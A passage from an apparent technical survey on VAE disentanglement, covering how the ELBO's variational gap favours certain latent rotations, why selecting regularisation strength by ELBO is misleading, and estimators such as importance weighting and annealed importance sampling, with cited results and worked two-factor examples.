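With a different set of measurements, the ELBO instead ranks the disentangled model first. Suppose one measurement equals 3z₁ plus noise and the other equals z₂ plus noise. Each measurement depends on only one factor, so WᵀW is diag(9, 1) and Λ is diag(10, 2). The true model has no gap, while its 45-degree rotation has a gap of ½ ln(36/20), or about 0.294 nats.

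If the columns are orthogonal and equally long, Λ is a multiple of the identity and no rotation changes it, so the variational gap is the same for every rotation. This happens in the two-factor example if we remove the first three measurements, leaving one of position and one of size.

| Measurements | Latents | Λ | Smallest gap (nats) | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | True factors | 5 on the diagonal, 3 off it | 0.223 | 1 |
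| Overlapping | Rotated by 45° | diag(8, 2) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Separate, unequal strength | True factors | diag(10, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Separate, unequal strength | Rotated by 45° | 6 on the diagonal, −4 off it | 0.294 | 0.71 |
| Separate, equal strength | Any angle | diag(2, 2) | 0 | 0.71 to 1 |

Near-ties also matter in practice. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) generated two independent factors that filled a square uniformly, embedded the square in three dimensions, and trained linear β-VAEs on the data. With equal scales, different restarts settled at arbitrary angles, and the average disentanglement score (a variant of the MIG) was 0.51. Stretching one factor by 1.2 raised the average to 0.76, though with a standard deviation of 0.25, and stretching it by 1.5 raised it to 0.98. Under the gap formula in the low-noise limit,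 the 45-degree rotation is worse by only 0.017 nats at a ratio of 1.2 and 0.080 at 1.5. Linear ICA could have separated the factors even at equal scales, because they are not Gaussian. The β-VAE has a Gaussian prior, and Rolínek and colleagues conclude that it separates factors by their variance rather than by their independence.

### Where linear training ends up

Because the gap is part of the training objective, it also determines which models are available to choose from. Lucas and colleagues studied this in a linear VAE, which has a linear decoder and an encoder with a linear mean and the same diagonal covariance for every observation. Its generative model is probabilistic principal component analysis, whose likelihood doesn't change when the latents are rotated. They proved that the maximum ELBO equals the maximum log-likelihood, and that the decoder's columns at that optimum are the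 scaled principal components of the data. This fixes the latent axes, up to order and sign, only if the components explain different amounts of variance.

They also proved that the ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood. Suppose training has reached a point where the gradient is zero but the decoder's columns are not orthogonal. A small rotation towards orthogonality leaves the likelihood unchanged and shrinks the gap. This raises the ELBO, so the point cannot be a maximum. On 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, the final ELBOs of linear VAEs were practically the same as the highest attainable likelihoods.

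The rotation argument also applies to the two-factor example. Training on the ELBO without a sparsity penalty would rotate every run towards 45 degrees and an MCC of 0.71, which is worse than the average of 0.90 for random angles. The pool would then contain no well-disentangled run, whichever score a practitioner used to choose from it. With the separate measurements of unequal strength, the same training would rotate every run towards the true factors.

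Lucas and colleagues note that the linear VAE guarantees about a unique optimum and local maxima fail in general once the encoder is a deeper network, even if the decoder stays linear. Optimisation also affects the score. In one of their linear experiments, training reached an ELBO of 950.7 with exact gradients and 939.3 with the usual sampled gradients. Their deep VAEs on MNIST, which learned the noise variance, ended with average ELBOs between −1,011 and −1,039, depending on the variance's initial value. Differences of this size could easily hide an ELBO advantage of a few tenths of a nat for one set of axes.

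*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) argues that, in the linear case, alignment with the principal components is disentanglement. Under its definition, a model is disentangled if the distribution of its noise-free outputs splits into independent one-dimensional factors and each latent controls one of them. For a linear Gaussian model, these factors lie along the principal components. By this standard, the rotated model in the two-factor example is disentangled for any fixed setting of the actions, and the model with position and size on separate axes is not. The definition describes what a VAE tends to find, but it does not help someone who needs a separate latent for each action.

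### From linear to neural decoders

Rolínek and colleagues explained why a similar alignment appears with neural decoders. They start from the polarised regime, a common state of trained VAEs in which some latents are passive and the rest are active. The encoder returns the prior for passive latents, and the decoder ignores them. Active latents get variances far below 1 from the encoder, so the KL term depends on those variances almost entirely through the sum of their logarithms. Making one active latent more precise without raising the KL term therefore means making another less precise.

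Near a given image, the decoder is approximately linear, with a matrix J of partial derivatives. Encoder noise of variance d_j in latent j therefore adds an expected squared reconstruction error of d_j times the squared length of J's jth column. To keep the total error small, the encoder should give more precision to latents with longer columns. With the best division of the budget, the remaining error depends on the product of the column lengths. Rotating the latents changes the individual lengths but not the volume that the columns span, and for a fixed volume the product is smallest when the columns are orthogonal.

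Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that maps two latents to three outputs. The squared column lengths are 50 and 3, and the smallest possible error is 24.5 in units set by the precision budget. After a 45-degree rotation, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error is 52.4. Before the rotation, one latent hardly affects the output and so needs little precision, but afterward both need a great deal. Principal component analysis also separates directions by how much variance they explain, so Rolínek and colleagues describe the VAE as performing a local version of it.

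Their theorem holds the encoder's means and the total precision fixed, up to rotations, and uses the linear approximation. Allen gives an exact condition for VAEs with Gaussian noise. With J and H for the decoder's first and second derivatives, and weight 1 on the KL term, the best Gaussian encoder satisfies

$$\Sigma_x^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[J^\top J - (x-f(z))^\top H\right]$$

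where Σ_x is the encoder's covariance at x. For a linear decoder H is zero, and the right-hand side is Λ again. A diagonal encoder can satisfy the equation only if the right-hand side is diagonal. But that side is an average over latents, and it has two terms, so off-diagonal entries can cancel without the columns of J being orthogonal at any particular point. Allen therefore claims only that diagonal encoders encourage orthogonality on average.

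Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing the diagonal encoder with one that could represent any covariance. On dSprites, a data set of simple white shapes that vary in position, size and orientation, the average disentanglement score was 0.33 with the diagonal encoder and 0.12 with the full one. A plain autoencoder, which has no encoder noise or KL term, scored 0.09. The decoder's measured distance from having orthogonal columns was 0.76 with the diagonal encoder, 1.73 with the full one and 1.86 for a random decoder. Among restarts of the same β-VAE, those with more nearly orthogonal decoders were better disentangled.

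These results support the proposed mechanism, but more strongly on some data sets than others. On MNIST, the distance from orthogonality was 1.59 for a VAE and 2.11 for a random decoder, so the columns remained far from orthogonal. On a simulated linear data set, the β-VAE scored an almost perfect 0.99. However, Rolínek and colleagues had doubled the scale of one of two perpendicular factors, which made the true factors the principal directions by construction, so the scores could not have revealed a preference for the wrong axes.

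The preference also depends on the choice of encoder. Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, point out that other patterns of zeros in the encoder's precision matrix would encourage other structures in the decoder. With a full covariance, the gap in the linear examples can be zero at every angle, in which case models with equal likelihoods also have equal ELBOs. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) explains that the method of comparing models across seeds also relies on the local-orthogonality account.

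### Moving the principal directions of image data

If VAEs disentangle images because the true factors lie along local principal directions, then changing those directions should spoil the disentanglement even when the factors stay the same. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested this on dSprites and on Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes with a single object in a coloured room.

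They first trained β-VAEs from several seeds and kept the most and least disentangled by MIG. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image, computed from the image's true factors. This training lowered the reconstruction error of a decoder that used the entangled latents and raised the error of one that used the disentangled latents. Both encoders stayed frozen and received the original images, so their KL terms did not change and the pattern could favour the entangled model only through reconstruction. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, no pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D.

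Zietlow and colleagues then trained new models on the altered images, with ten seeds per method. As a control, they also trained on images with random pixel noise of the same maximum size. The comparison included SlowVAE, a VAE whose prior assumes that few factors change at once over time, and permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which uses time structure but is not a VAE and does not train on an ELBO. The average MIG scores were:

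| Method | Shapes3D original | Shapes3D altered | Shapes3D noise | dSprites original | dSprites altered | dSprites noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

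On Shapes3D, every VAE lost more than half of its score on the altered images, while PCL was unaffected. Random noise did not cause comparable losses. Even SlowVAE, whose model has a proof of identifiability, depended on the variance structure of the images. The evidence from dSprites is weaker because random noise also lowered the scores of most VAEs, and it hurt FactorVAE more than the designed pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the low variance of dSprites images, in which noise can hide minor factors such as orientation.

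The size of the drop depends on the metric. For the β-VAE on Shapes3D, DCI disentanglement fell from 0.73 to 0.43, and random noise alone lowered it to 0.56. The VAEs' scores recovered somewhat only at high regularisation strengths, once the models had begun to use fewer latents than there were factors, and Zietlow and colleagues discarded those runs.

The experiment shows that the alignment between factors and principal directions is a property of these data sets, and that faint changes to the images can destroy it. It did not compare held-out ELBOs, so it does not measure how often selection by the ELBO would fail. The entangled β-VAEs trained on the original Shapes3D images repeatedly encoded wall colour and orientation in two shared latents, with colour as the angle and orientation as the distance from the centre, rather than mixing factors at random. Zietlow and colleagues see hints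 here of clearly distinct local optima, which the linear theory does not predict.

### The case for welcoming the gap

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022) take a more favourable view of the gap in *Embrace the Gap*. They argue that it adds a preference to the likelihood in the form of independent mechanism analysis (IMA). IMA assumes that each factor influences the observation in its own way, and expresses this assumption as the orthogonality condition that Simon and colleagues also use. If the preference suits the data, the combined objective may do better than likelihood alone.

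Their theorem describes the ELBO with the best possible encoder as the decoder's noise variance σ² approaches zero:

$$\text{ELBO}^*(x) = \log p(x) - c_{\text{IMA}} + O(\sigma^2), \qquad c_{\text{IMA}} = \sum_k \log\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k}\right\| - \log|\det J|$$

The quantity c_IMA is never negative, and it is zero when the columns of J are orthogonal. Maximising the ELBO in this limit therefore means maximising the likelihood with a penalty for non-orthogonal columns. If the true decoder has orthogonal columns, its penalty is zero, and entangled models with non-orthogonal columns score worse even when they fit equally well.

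The theorem requires a Gaussian decoder with equal noise in every direction and a diagonal Gaussian encoder that can represent any mean and variance functions. The latents must be independent and have a smooth, log-concave prior, such as a Gaussian. The decoder must also be invertible with bounded derivatives, and the observation must have as many dimensions as the latent vector. Image models usually don't meet the last condition. A real encoder may also be worse than the best possible one, which adds to the gap for reasons unrelated to the axes.

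Both linear examples can meet all of these conditions. The second already has two measurements for two factors, and the first can use a two-by-two matrix W with the same WᵀW. As the noise vanishes, σ² cancels from the gap formula and leaves c_IMA. In the example with overlapping measurements, the gap at the true factors grows from 0.223 nats at σ² = 1 to 0.383 at σ² = 0.1 and approaches 0.413 in the limit, while the rotated model still has no gap. In the example with separate measurements, the true model has no gap, and the penalty on its 45-degree rotation approaches 0.511. The theorem holds in both examples, but the penalty favors the true model only when the measurements are separate. Lower noise increases the penalty in both, so it also strengthens the preference for the wrong model when the measurements overlap.

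We cannot tell from a fitted model which case applies. In the linear Gaussian setting, we can always rotate the latents to make the decoder's columns orthogonal without worsening the fit. A c_IMA near zero in a trained model is therefore not evidence that the true decoder had orthogonal columns. In the two-factor example, the only evidence against the rotated model is its denser action graph, which the plain ELBO does not include.

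To test the theorem, Reizinger and colleagues fixed a decoder with non-orthogonal columns and trained only the encoder. As the noise shrank, the ELBO approached the penalised likelihood rather than the plain one, as the theorem predicts. To test the theorem's usefulness, they generated three-dimensional data with Möbius transformations, which preserve angles and so satisfy the IMA assumption. Lower noise led to a lower c_IMA and a higher MCC. The MCC fell when they applied a further linear map to the data that made the true columns non-orthogonal.

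Reizinger and colleagues also trained an ordinary VAE, with no additional weight on the KL term, on images of sprites that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. The best model reached correlations of 0.996, 0.989, 0.933 and 0.989 with these factors. During training, the MCC tended to rise as c_IMA fell. The setting was favourable because they left out shape and rotation, which are known to cause difficulties, and gave both the true factors and the model's prior a Beta distribution. They expected the remaining factors to satisfy the IMA assumption approximately, and they suggest that this choice of data probably explains their success.

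The argument also works only if orthogonality identifies the factors. In 2022, Reizinger and colleagues could cite only partial results on this. Simon and colleagues have since proved identifiability for a broader class, and they offer this as part of the reason VAEs succeed on synthetic data. Their theorem does not cover either linear example because both have two Gaussian factors. The example with overlapping measurements also violates the theorem's orthogonality assumption.

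### Colour axes in image models

Most of this evidence comes from synthetic images with known factors. Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, studied models trained on natural images. Removing the correlations between colour signals in such images is known to yield one axis for brightness and two opponent axes, red–green and blue–yellow. If VAEs follow the principal directions of their data, these axes should appear in their latents.

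Santamaria and colleagues added a constant to one latent channel at a time and decoded the result. In VAEs with only three channels, one channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled the opponent colours. In VAEs with more channels, several channels could shift the image towards the same colour, and a single channel usually changed a mixture of colours. Adding a large constant also altered edges and textures. The VAEs of five text-to-image models, which had between 4 and 32 channels, still had brightness and opponent-colour directions, but finding them required a separate principal component analysis of how the channels affected colour.

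This fits the prediction about which directions such models learn, but it is weak evidence that the variational gap is responsible. Plain autoencoders with three channels showed the same alignment, although nothing in their objective favours one rotation over another. The text-to-image VAEs also train with a KL weight of around 10⁻⁶ and other losses that reward realistic images, so their objective is far from the ELBO.

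Even the clean three-channel case would suit only some users. Someone who wanted brightness as a separate factor would find it on one axis. But hue and saturation would each be spread over the other two axes, because hue is an angle in the plane of the two opponent colours and saturation is the distance from its centre.

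## Reading the bound as regularisation grows

People who train models at several regularisation strengths usually plot each model's plain ELBO against the strength and look for a peak. When training is exact, most of the curve's shape follows from simple algebra that does not involve the factors, and the ELBO can fall without any loss of fit. A falling curve therefore does not necessarily mean that the penalty is damaging the fit, and a peak may not be the best compromise between fit and disentanglement.

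### The shape under exact optimisation

Let E be a model's plain ELBO on the training data, with the encoder counted as part of the model. Let R be its penalty, such as the number of graph edges or the total correlation. Training at strength λ maximises E − λR. Suppose model 1 is the best at strength λ₁ and model 2 is the best at a larger strength λ₂. If we exchange the two, so that each competes at the other's strength, neither can win:

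$$E_1 - \lambda_1 R_1 \ge E_2 - \lambda_1 R_2, \qquad E_2 - \lambda_2 R_2 \ge E_1 - \lambda_2 R_1$$

Adding the two inequalities leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(R₁ − R₂) ≥ 0, so R₁ is at least as large as R₂. The first inequality then gives

$$E_1 - E_2 \ge \lambda_1 (R_1 - R_2) \ge 0$$

The plain ELBO cannot rise as the penalty gets stronger, as long as the models being compared come from the same class, train on the same data and reach their global optimum.

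The β-VAE objective equals the ELBO minus (β − 1) times the KL term, so the same argument applies with λ = β − 1. From β = 1 upwards, the plain ELBO cannot rise with β. Below 1, λ is negative and, by the second inequality, the ELBO cannot fall as β increases towards 1. The highest ELBO is at β = 1, possibly tied with other values. Choosing β by training ELBO therefore selects β = 1 or the weakest penalty on the grid, whatever the factors are.

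The argument covers one penalty at a time, but the mechanism-sparsity objective has two, weighted by α_z for edges between latents and α_a for edges from actions. If α_a rises while α_z stays fixed above zero, the ELBO minus the α_z penalty cannot rise. The plain ELBO still can, if training replaces action edges with latent edges that fit better.

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that maximum likelihood gives no reason to choose a constrained model over a more flexible one that includes it as a special case. A marginal likelihood that averages over a model's parameters can favour the constrained model. In Bayesian principal component analysis, for example, it recovers the true number of dimensions, while maximum likelihood always picks the largest number available. A VAE does not get this benefit,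 because its ELBO averages only over z.

### The penalty in the two-factor example

Any change in the ELBO between two strengths splits into two parts:

$$\Delta\,\text{ELBO} = \Delta \log p(x) - \Delta\,\text{gap}$$

In the two-factor example, suppose the encoder is diagonal and the training objective subtracts a penalty α for each edge of the action graph. We first compare only the rotations of the true model, which are the models that reproduce the data distribution exactly. The 45-degree rotation is the best of those with four edges and has no gap. The true model has two edges and a gap of 0.223 nats. Relative to the highest attainable log-likelihood, the training objective is −4α for the rotated model and −0.223 − 2α for the true model. These values are equal at α ≈ 0.11.

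When α passes this value, the optimum switches from the entangled model to the true one. The MCC jumps from 0.71 to 1 and the plain ELBO drops by 0.223 nats. The log-likelihood is the same on both sides of the switch, so the drop comes entirely from a larger gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood, although on a plot it looks like a trade-off between fit and disentanglement. Someone who selected by the ELBO would keep α below 0.11 and end up with the entangled model.

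Real training can also reach models that do not fit the data exactly, and some of them have higher ELBOs than the true model. The table shows log-likelihood and ELBO in nats, relative to the highest attainable log-likelihood. As before, r₁ and r₂ are the rotated latents, proportional to the sum and difference of position and size.

| Model | Edges | Log-likelihood | Gap | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
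| Rotated by 45°, all effects kept | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True factors | 2 | 0 | 0.223 | −0.223 |
| Rotated by 45°, actions affect only r₁ | 2 | −0.130 | 0 | −0.130 |
| Rotated by 45°, no action effects | 0 | −0.340 | 0 | −0.340 |

The third model treats the actions' effect on r₂ as noise. This worsens the fit only slightly, because the measurements record r₂ only weakly. The model has a higher ELBO than the true model and the same number of edges, so it scores higher at every α. With a diagonal encoder and unrestricted training, no penalty strength makes the true model the optimum.

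This is consistent with the sparsity theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues, which assumes an encoder flexible enough to represent the true posterior. If the encoder can represent correlations, all the gaps in the table become zero and the true model is best for any α between 0 and about 0.17, so the ELBO is flat over this range. Above 0.17, the penalty outweighs what the edges contribute, and the graph loses both edges at once. The log-likelihood then falls by 0.34 nats and the ELBO falls with it, which does reflect a worse fit.

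Raising β would not help in this example either. The rotated decoder has the higher β-VAE objective at every β, even when we re-optimise the diagonal encoder each time.

### Why a measured curve can rise

Measured ELBOs sometimes rise with regularisation. When they do, one of the conditions of the exchange argument has failed, and the rise may be unrelated to disentanglement.

When the ELBO rises with regularisation, the most common reason is that people score models on held-out data, while the argument that it should fall concerns training data. *InfoVAE* (Zhao, Song and Ermon, 2017) gives an extreme example with only two training points, −1 and 1. The encoder can map them to Gaussians that grow narrower and further apart, and the decoder can then place an increasingly narrow spike on each point. The training ELBO and the variational gap both grow without limit, but the log-likelihood grows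 faster than the gap. New points would fall outside the spikes and score very badly, so a penalty that prevented this solution would raise the held-out ELBO.

Overfitting can also occur mainly in the encoder. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, trained several VAEs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and found that the encoder overfitted more than the decoder in all of them. At the end of training, a model with a larger encoder and another with a more flexible family of approximate posteriors had similar log-likelihoods on validation images, but the model with the larger encoder had a much lower ELBO. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that limiting the encoder's capacity can keep both the encoder and the decoder from overfitting. If a disentanglement penalty happens to have this effect, it will raise the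 held-out ELBO.

Training can also stop at a poor local optimum. A penalty changes the path of training, which may then end at a higher plain ELBO. The final ELBOs of the deep VAEs trained by Lucas and colleagues depended on the starting value of the noise variance, which shows how much the result can depend on the path. Finally, a penalty can make the posterior easier for the encoder to predict. The encoder then comes closer to the best it could do, and the ELBO rises even if the likelihood stays the same.

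### Two parts of the gap

To recognise this last case, we need to divide the gap further. An encoder is a single network that has to produce an approximate posterior for every observation. Cremer and colleagues compare its output q with q*, the best member of the same family for one particular observation:

$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \text{ELBO}(q^*)}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\text{ELBO}(q^*) - \text{ELBO}(q)}_{\text{amortisation gap}}$$

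The approximation gap arises when the variational family is too restrictive, for instance because it allows no correlations. If the encoder does not find the best member of that family, there is also an amortisation gap. In the two-factor example, the 0.223 nats are entirely an approximation gap, and an encoder that returned the wrong mean or variances would add an amortisation gap.

Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps on training images for VAEs with diagonal Gaussian encoders. Their third data set was CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, which they reduced to one bit per colour channel.

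| Data set | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortisation gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10, reduced | 14.75 | 37.47 |

Only the approximation gap can produce the preference for particular axes described in the previous section, and on the two harder data sets it was smaller than the amortisation gap. A larger encoder reduced the amortisation gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. The change on MNIST is as large as the difference between the true and the rotated model in the two-factor example, so a slightly better encoder could reverse a ranking that depended on the axes.

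The approximation gap also depends on how well the decoder adapts to the encoder. Cremer and colleagues trained one MNIST model with a diagonal Gaussian encoder and another with a much more flexible encoder family. The best diagonal Gaussians fell 1.43 nats short of the log-likelihood for the first model and 24.6 nats short for the second. Larger decoders adapted better, with an approximation gap of 3.90 nats for no hidden layers, 1.83 for two and 1.63 for four. The decoder adapts because the ELBO forces training to trade likelihood against ease of inference, as Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015) describe in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*. A small approximation gap may therefore mean that the decoder was trained to suit the encoder.

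### Measuring which part has changed

If the ELBO changes between two strengths, the following procedure can locate the change:

1. Estimate log p(x) for each model on the same held-out observations.
2. For each observation, optimise the mean and variances of the approximate posterior directly, starting from the encoder's output or from the prior, while the decoder stays fixed. This gives ELBO(q*).
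3. Subtract to get the approximation and amortisation gaps.
4. Repeat for several seeds at each strength, and compare the changes with the spread between seeds.

If the log-likelihood falls, the penalty has removed something the model needs to fit the data. If only the amortisation gap grows, the encoder needs more training or more capacity. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) suggests refining the encoder's output iteratively for each observation, or using a richer variational family if the approximation gap is the problem. If only the approximation gap grows, the stronger penalty may have moved the latents to axes that suit the encoder less well, as in the two-factor example, but those axes could still be the right ones.

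The cheapest estimate of log p(x) is the importance-weighted bound of Burda and colleagues. It draws k latents from the encoder and averages their weights before taking the logarithm:

$$w_i = \frac{p(x,z_i)}{q(z_i|x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{w_1 + \dots + w_k}{k}\right]$$

The importance-weighted bound with k samples equals the ELBO when k = 1. It never falls as k increases, and it approaches log p(x) if the ratio p(x,z)/q(z|x) is bounded. The computation required is proportional to k, and Cremer and colleagues used 5,000 samples per image.

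Because the samples come from the encoder, a poor encoder can make the likelihood estimate too low. In the two-factor example, the rotated model's encoder is exact, so a single sample gives the correct likelihood. At the true factors, the best diagonal encoder has variance 1/5 in every direction, but the posterior has variance 1/2 along one of them. The ratio of the posterior density to the encoder density is therefore unbounded, and the weights have infinite variance. For any finite k, the bound still ranks the true model below the rotated one, although their likelihoods are equal.

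Annealed importance sampling (AIS) estimates p(x) without relying on the encoder. Wu, Burda and colleagues applied it to VAEs and other models with a neural decoder in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016). AIS draws a latent from the prior and passes through a sequence of distributions proportional to p(z)p(x|z)^t, with t increasing from 0 to 1. At each step, it multiplies a weight by the ratio of the new density to the old one, then moves the latent with a few steps of a Markov chain. The final weight, averaged over runs, is an unbiased estimate of p(x). The logarithm of this estimate tends to be below log p(x), and the probability that it exceeds log p(x) by more than b nats is below e^(−b).

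This accuracy takes a lot of computation. Cremer and colleagues ran 100 chains per image, each with 10,000 intermediate distributions and 10 gradient steps per distribution, or ten million gradient steps per image. Evaluating 300 models on 1,000 images each would take three trillion. Wu and colleagues made AIS faster by starting it from the encoder's output, but this makes the estimate depend on the encoder again.

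Annealed importance sampling (AIS) can be badly wrong when it is run with too little computation. For a VAE trained on MNIST, *Optimization of Annealed Importance Sampling Hyperparameters* (2022) reports a negative log-likelihood of 95.7 from the encoder network, while several of the sampling estimates were between 193 and 217. Errors that large would hide differences in likelihood between models trained with different regularisation strengths.

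Running AIS backwards as well, from an exact posterior sample, provides a check by giving an upper bound on log p(x). This method, bidirectional Monte Carlo, works only on data simulated from the model, because the latents that produced real observations are unknown. Cremer and colleagues found that the upper and lower bounds lay within 0.1 nats of each other on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and within 1 nat on the reduced CIFAR-10. A difference of 0.223 nats in the gap would therefore be detectable on the first two datasets but not on the third. The check also assumes that simulated images resemble real ones, which is least likely for models that fit poorly.

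Measuring the gaps by refining the approximate posterior for each image introduces its own errors. Cremer and colleagues optimised each posterior until the ELBO had failed to improve in ten successive checks, 100 steps apart, and compute limited them to 1,000 images, or 100 for CIFAR-10. If the optimisation stops too early, part of the amortisation gap is counted as approximation gap. An underestimate of log p(x) shrinks the measured approximation gap by the same amount.

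Differences between seeds add more noise. For five MNIST models with a learned noise variance, Lucas and colleagues report an average ELBO of −1,011.1 with a spread of 2.7 nats. If that spread is a standard deviation, reliably detecting a difference of 0.223 nats between two averages would take more than a thousand seeds at each regularisation strength.

Even a perfect estimate of log p(x) would not break the ties. In the two-factor example, it would show that moving from the entangled model to the true one does not worsen the fit, which is a good reason not to reject the stronger penalty but no reason to prefer it.

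### How much the latents carry

The likelihood and the gap are one way to split the ELBO. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, instead use the two terms that people compute anyway. They call the average KL term the rate R, and the average negative reconstruction term the distortion D, so that ELBO = −(R + D). If H is the entropy of the data, the mutual information I between the observations and the encoder's latents satisfies

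$$H - D \le I \le R$$

A low rate R guarantees that the latents carry little information. Models with the same sum of rate and distortion, R + D, have the same ELBO, but their latents may store anywhere from almost nothing to almost everything about the data. They can store almost nothing when the decoder is powerful enough to model the data without using z.

Alemi and colleagues built a small example with a binary latent variable and noisy observations that share 0.5 nats of information with it. Their model was flexible enough to fit the data with or without its latents. Trained on the ELBO, it matched the data distribution but had a rate of only 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model to minimise distortion at a target rate of 0.5 nats, it again matched the data, and its latents formed two clusters that closely reproduced the true variable. They set the target using knowledge of the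 true process, which a practitioner would not have.

On MNIST, they trained 12 architectures at values of β from 0.1 to 10, for a total of 209 runs. One architecture, with a powerful decoder that predicts pixels one after another, gave these results:

| β | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | ELBO (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | −161 |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | −128 |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 |
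| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 |

The ELBO peaks at β = 1, and the rate falls as β increases, as the exchange argument predicts. Between β = 1 and β = 1.1, the ELBO drops by only 0.3 nats while the latents lose almost all their information. The reconstructions preserve the digit's class and stroke width at β = 1 but are unrelated to the input at β = 1.1. The highest ELBO of all 209 runs, −80.2, comes from a model with a rate of zero. Selecting by the ELBO would have picked a model that ignores its latents, which is why Alemi and colleagues recommend reporting rate and distortion separately.

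A linear model can fail in the same way. Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, studied Gaussian data and a linear β-VAE whose decoder learns a full noise covariance. They proved that for any β above 1, repeatedly applying the conditions for an optimum shrinks the encoder's dependence on the data to zero. The decoder can then match the data's covariance with noise alone, so the model still reaches the highest attainable likelihood with a KL term of zero. The optimal ELBO would therefore stay at its β = 1 value as β increased, even though the latents had become useless.

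Vu and colleagues also trained convolutional β-VAEs on three image data sets, with β from 1 to 256 and ten seeds each. These decoders treated pixels as independent given z, and the loss of information was more gradual. The MIG peaked at intermediate values of β and then declined. Under exact optimisation the ELBO peaks at β = 1, so using it to choose β would not select those values. Vu and colleagues' procedure for choosing β combines reconstruction error with the MIG, and computing the MIG requires the true factors.

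Rate can reveal that latents have collapsed, but not whether they are entangled. In the two-factor example, the average rate is 1.39 nats for the rotated model and 1.50 for the true one. With an encoder that can represent correlations, the two models have identical rates and distortions.

### Decoder variance as a second β

With a Gaussian decoder, the noise variance σ² has much the same effect as β. The reconstruction term is the negative squared error divided by 2σ², plus a normalising term, −(n/2) log(2πσ²) for n pixels, which is constant when σ² is fixed. If σ² = 1, the β-VAE therefore maximises −½(squared error) − β KL, ignoring the constant. Dividing by β does not change the optimum and gives −(squared error)/(2β) − KL, which is the plain ELBO with noise variance β, minus its normalising term. In general, training with weight β and variance σ² gives the same encoder and mean reconstructions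 as training a plain VAE with variance βσ².

The statement that the ELBO peaks at β = 1 therefore depends on keeping σ² the same in training and scoring. Lucas and colleagues trained plain VAEs on MNIST at several fixed noise variances, and then tuned the variance to each trained model before scoring it again:

| σ² during training | ELBO | ELBO after tuning σ² | Collapsed latents |
|---|---|---|---|
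| 0.1 | −3,697 | −1,191 | 3% |
| 1 | −1,022 | −1,018 | 27% |
| 10 | −1,450 | −1,098 | 90% |

A latent counts as collapsed here if its approximate posterior stays within 0.01 nats of the prior for at least 99% of images. Someone who had fixed σ² at 0.1 could describe the same three models as having β = 1, 10 and 100. After tuning, the ELBO would then peak at β = 10. This peak would provide information about the noise level of the pixels but not about the factors, and rescaling the pixel values would move it. A plot of ELBO against β is hard to interpret unless readers know the noise variance and whether it was tuned.

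### Where the best ELBO lies in factorised VAEs

Chen, Xiang and Wang (2025), in *Disentangling Granularity*, ran a much larger search for settings with the best ELBO. They modified the β-TCVAE to penalise dependence between groups of latents but not within them. When each group contains one latent, the model is the ordinary β-TCVAE. They define disentangling granularity as the group size relative to the largest size allowed. They trained more than 100,000 models on five data sets, varying the granularity, the number of latents and the capacity of the network, with β set to 2, 5 or 10.

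On every data set, the average granularity of the models with the best ELBO at each network capacity formed a V when plotted against capacity. The best groups were large for small networks, smaller for medium ones and large again for the largest. Stronger penalties shifted the curve towards larger groups. A suitable grouping gave a better ELBO than the ordinary β-TCVAE, except in some cases on dSprites.

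This pattern is mostly compatible with the exchange argument. Dependence between groups can never exceed dependence between single latents, so grouping weakens the penalty, and at β above 1 a weaker penalty should usually reduce the ELBO less. Very large groups also reduce the ELBO, because the objective then leaves out dependence within groups, which the plain ELBO includes with a weight of 1. An intermediate group size can therefore give the highest ELBO even with exact optimisation. Training lasted only 20,000 iterations, so some of the pattern may also reflect how quickly different models learn.

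Chen, Xiang and Wang interpret the V as a match between group size and the complexity of the features that a single latent can hold. They also report higher average MIG scores for the grouped model than for β-TCVAE and other standard methods, though with a wider spread. These comparisons between methods do not establish that the runs with the best ELBOs were also the best disentangled. The best granularity changed with the network and with β while the factors in the images stayed the same, so it cannot depend on the factors alone.

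## Testing unsupervised scores against known factors

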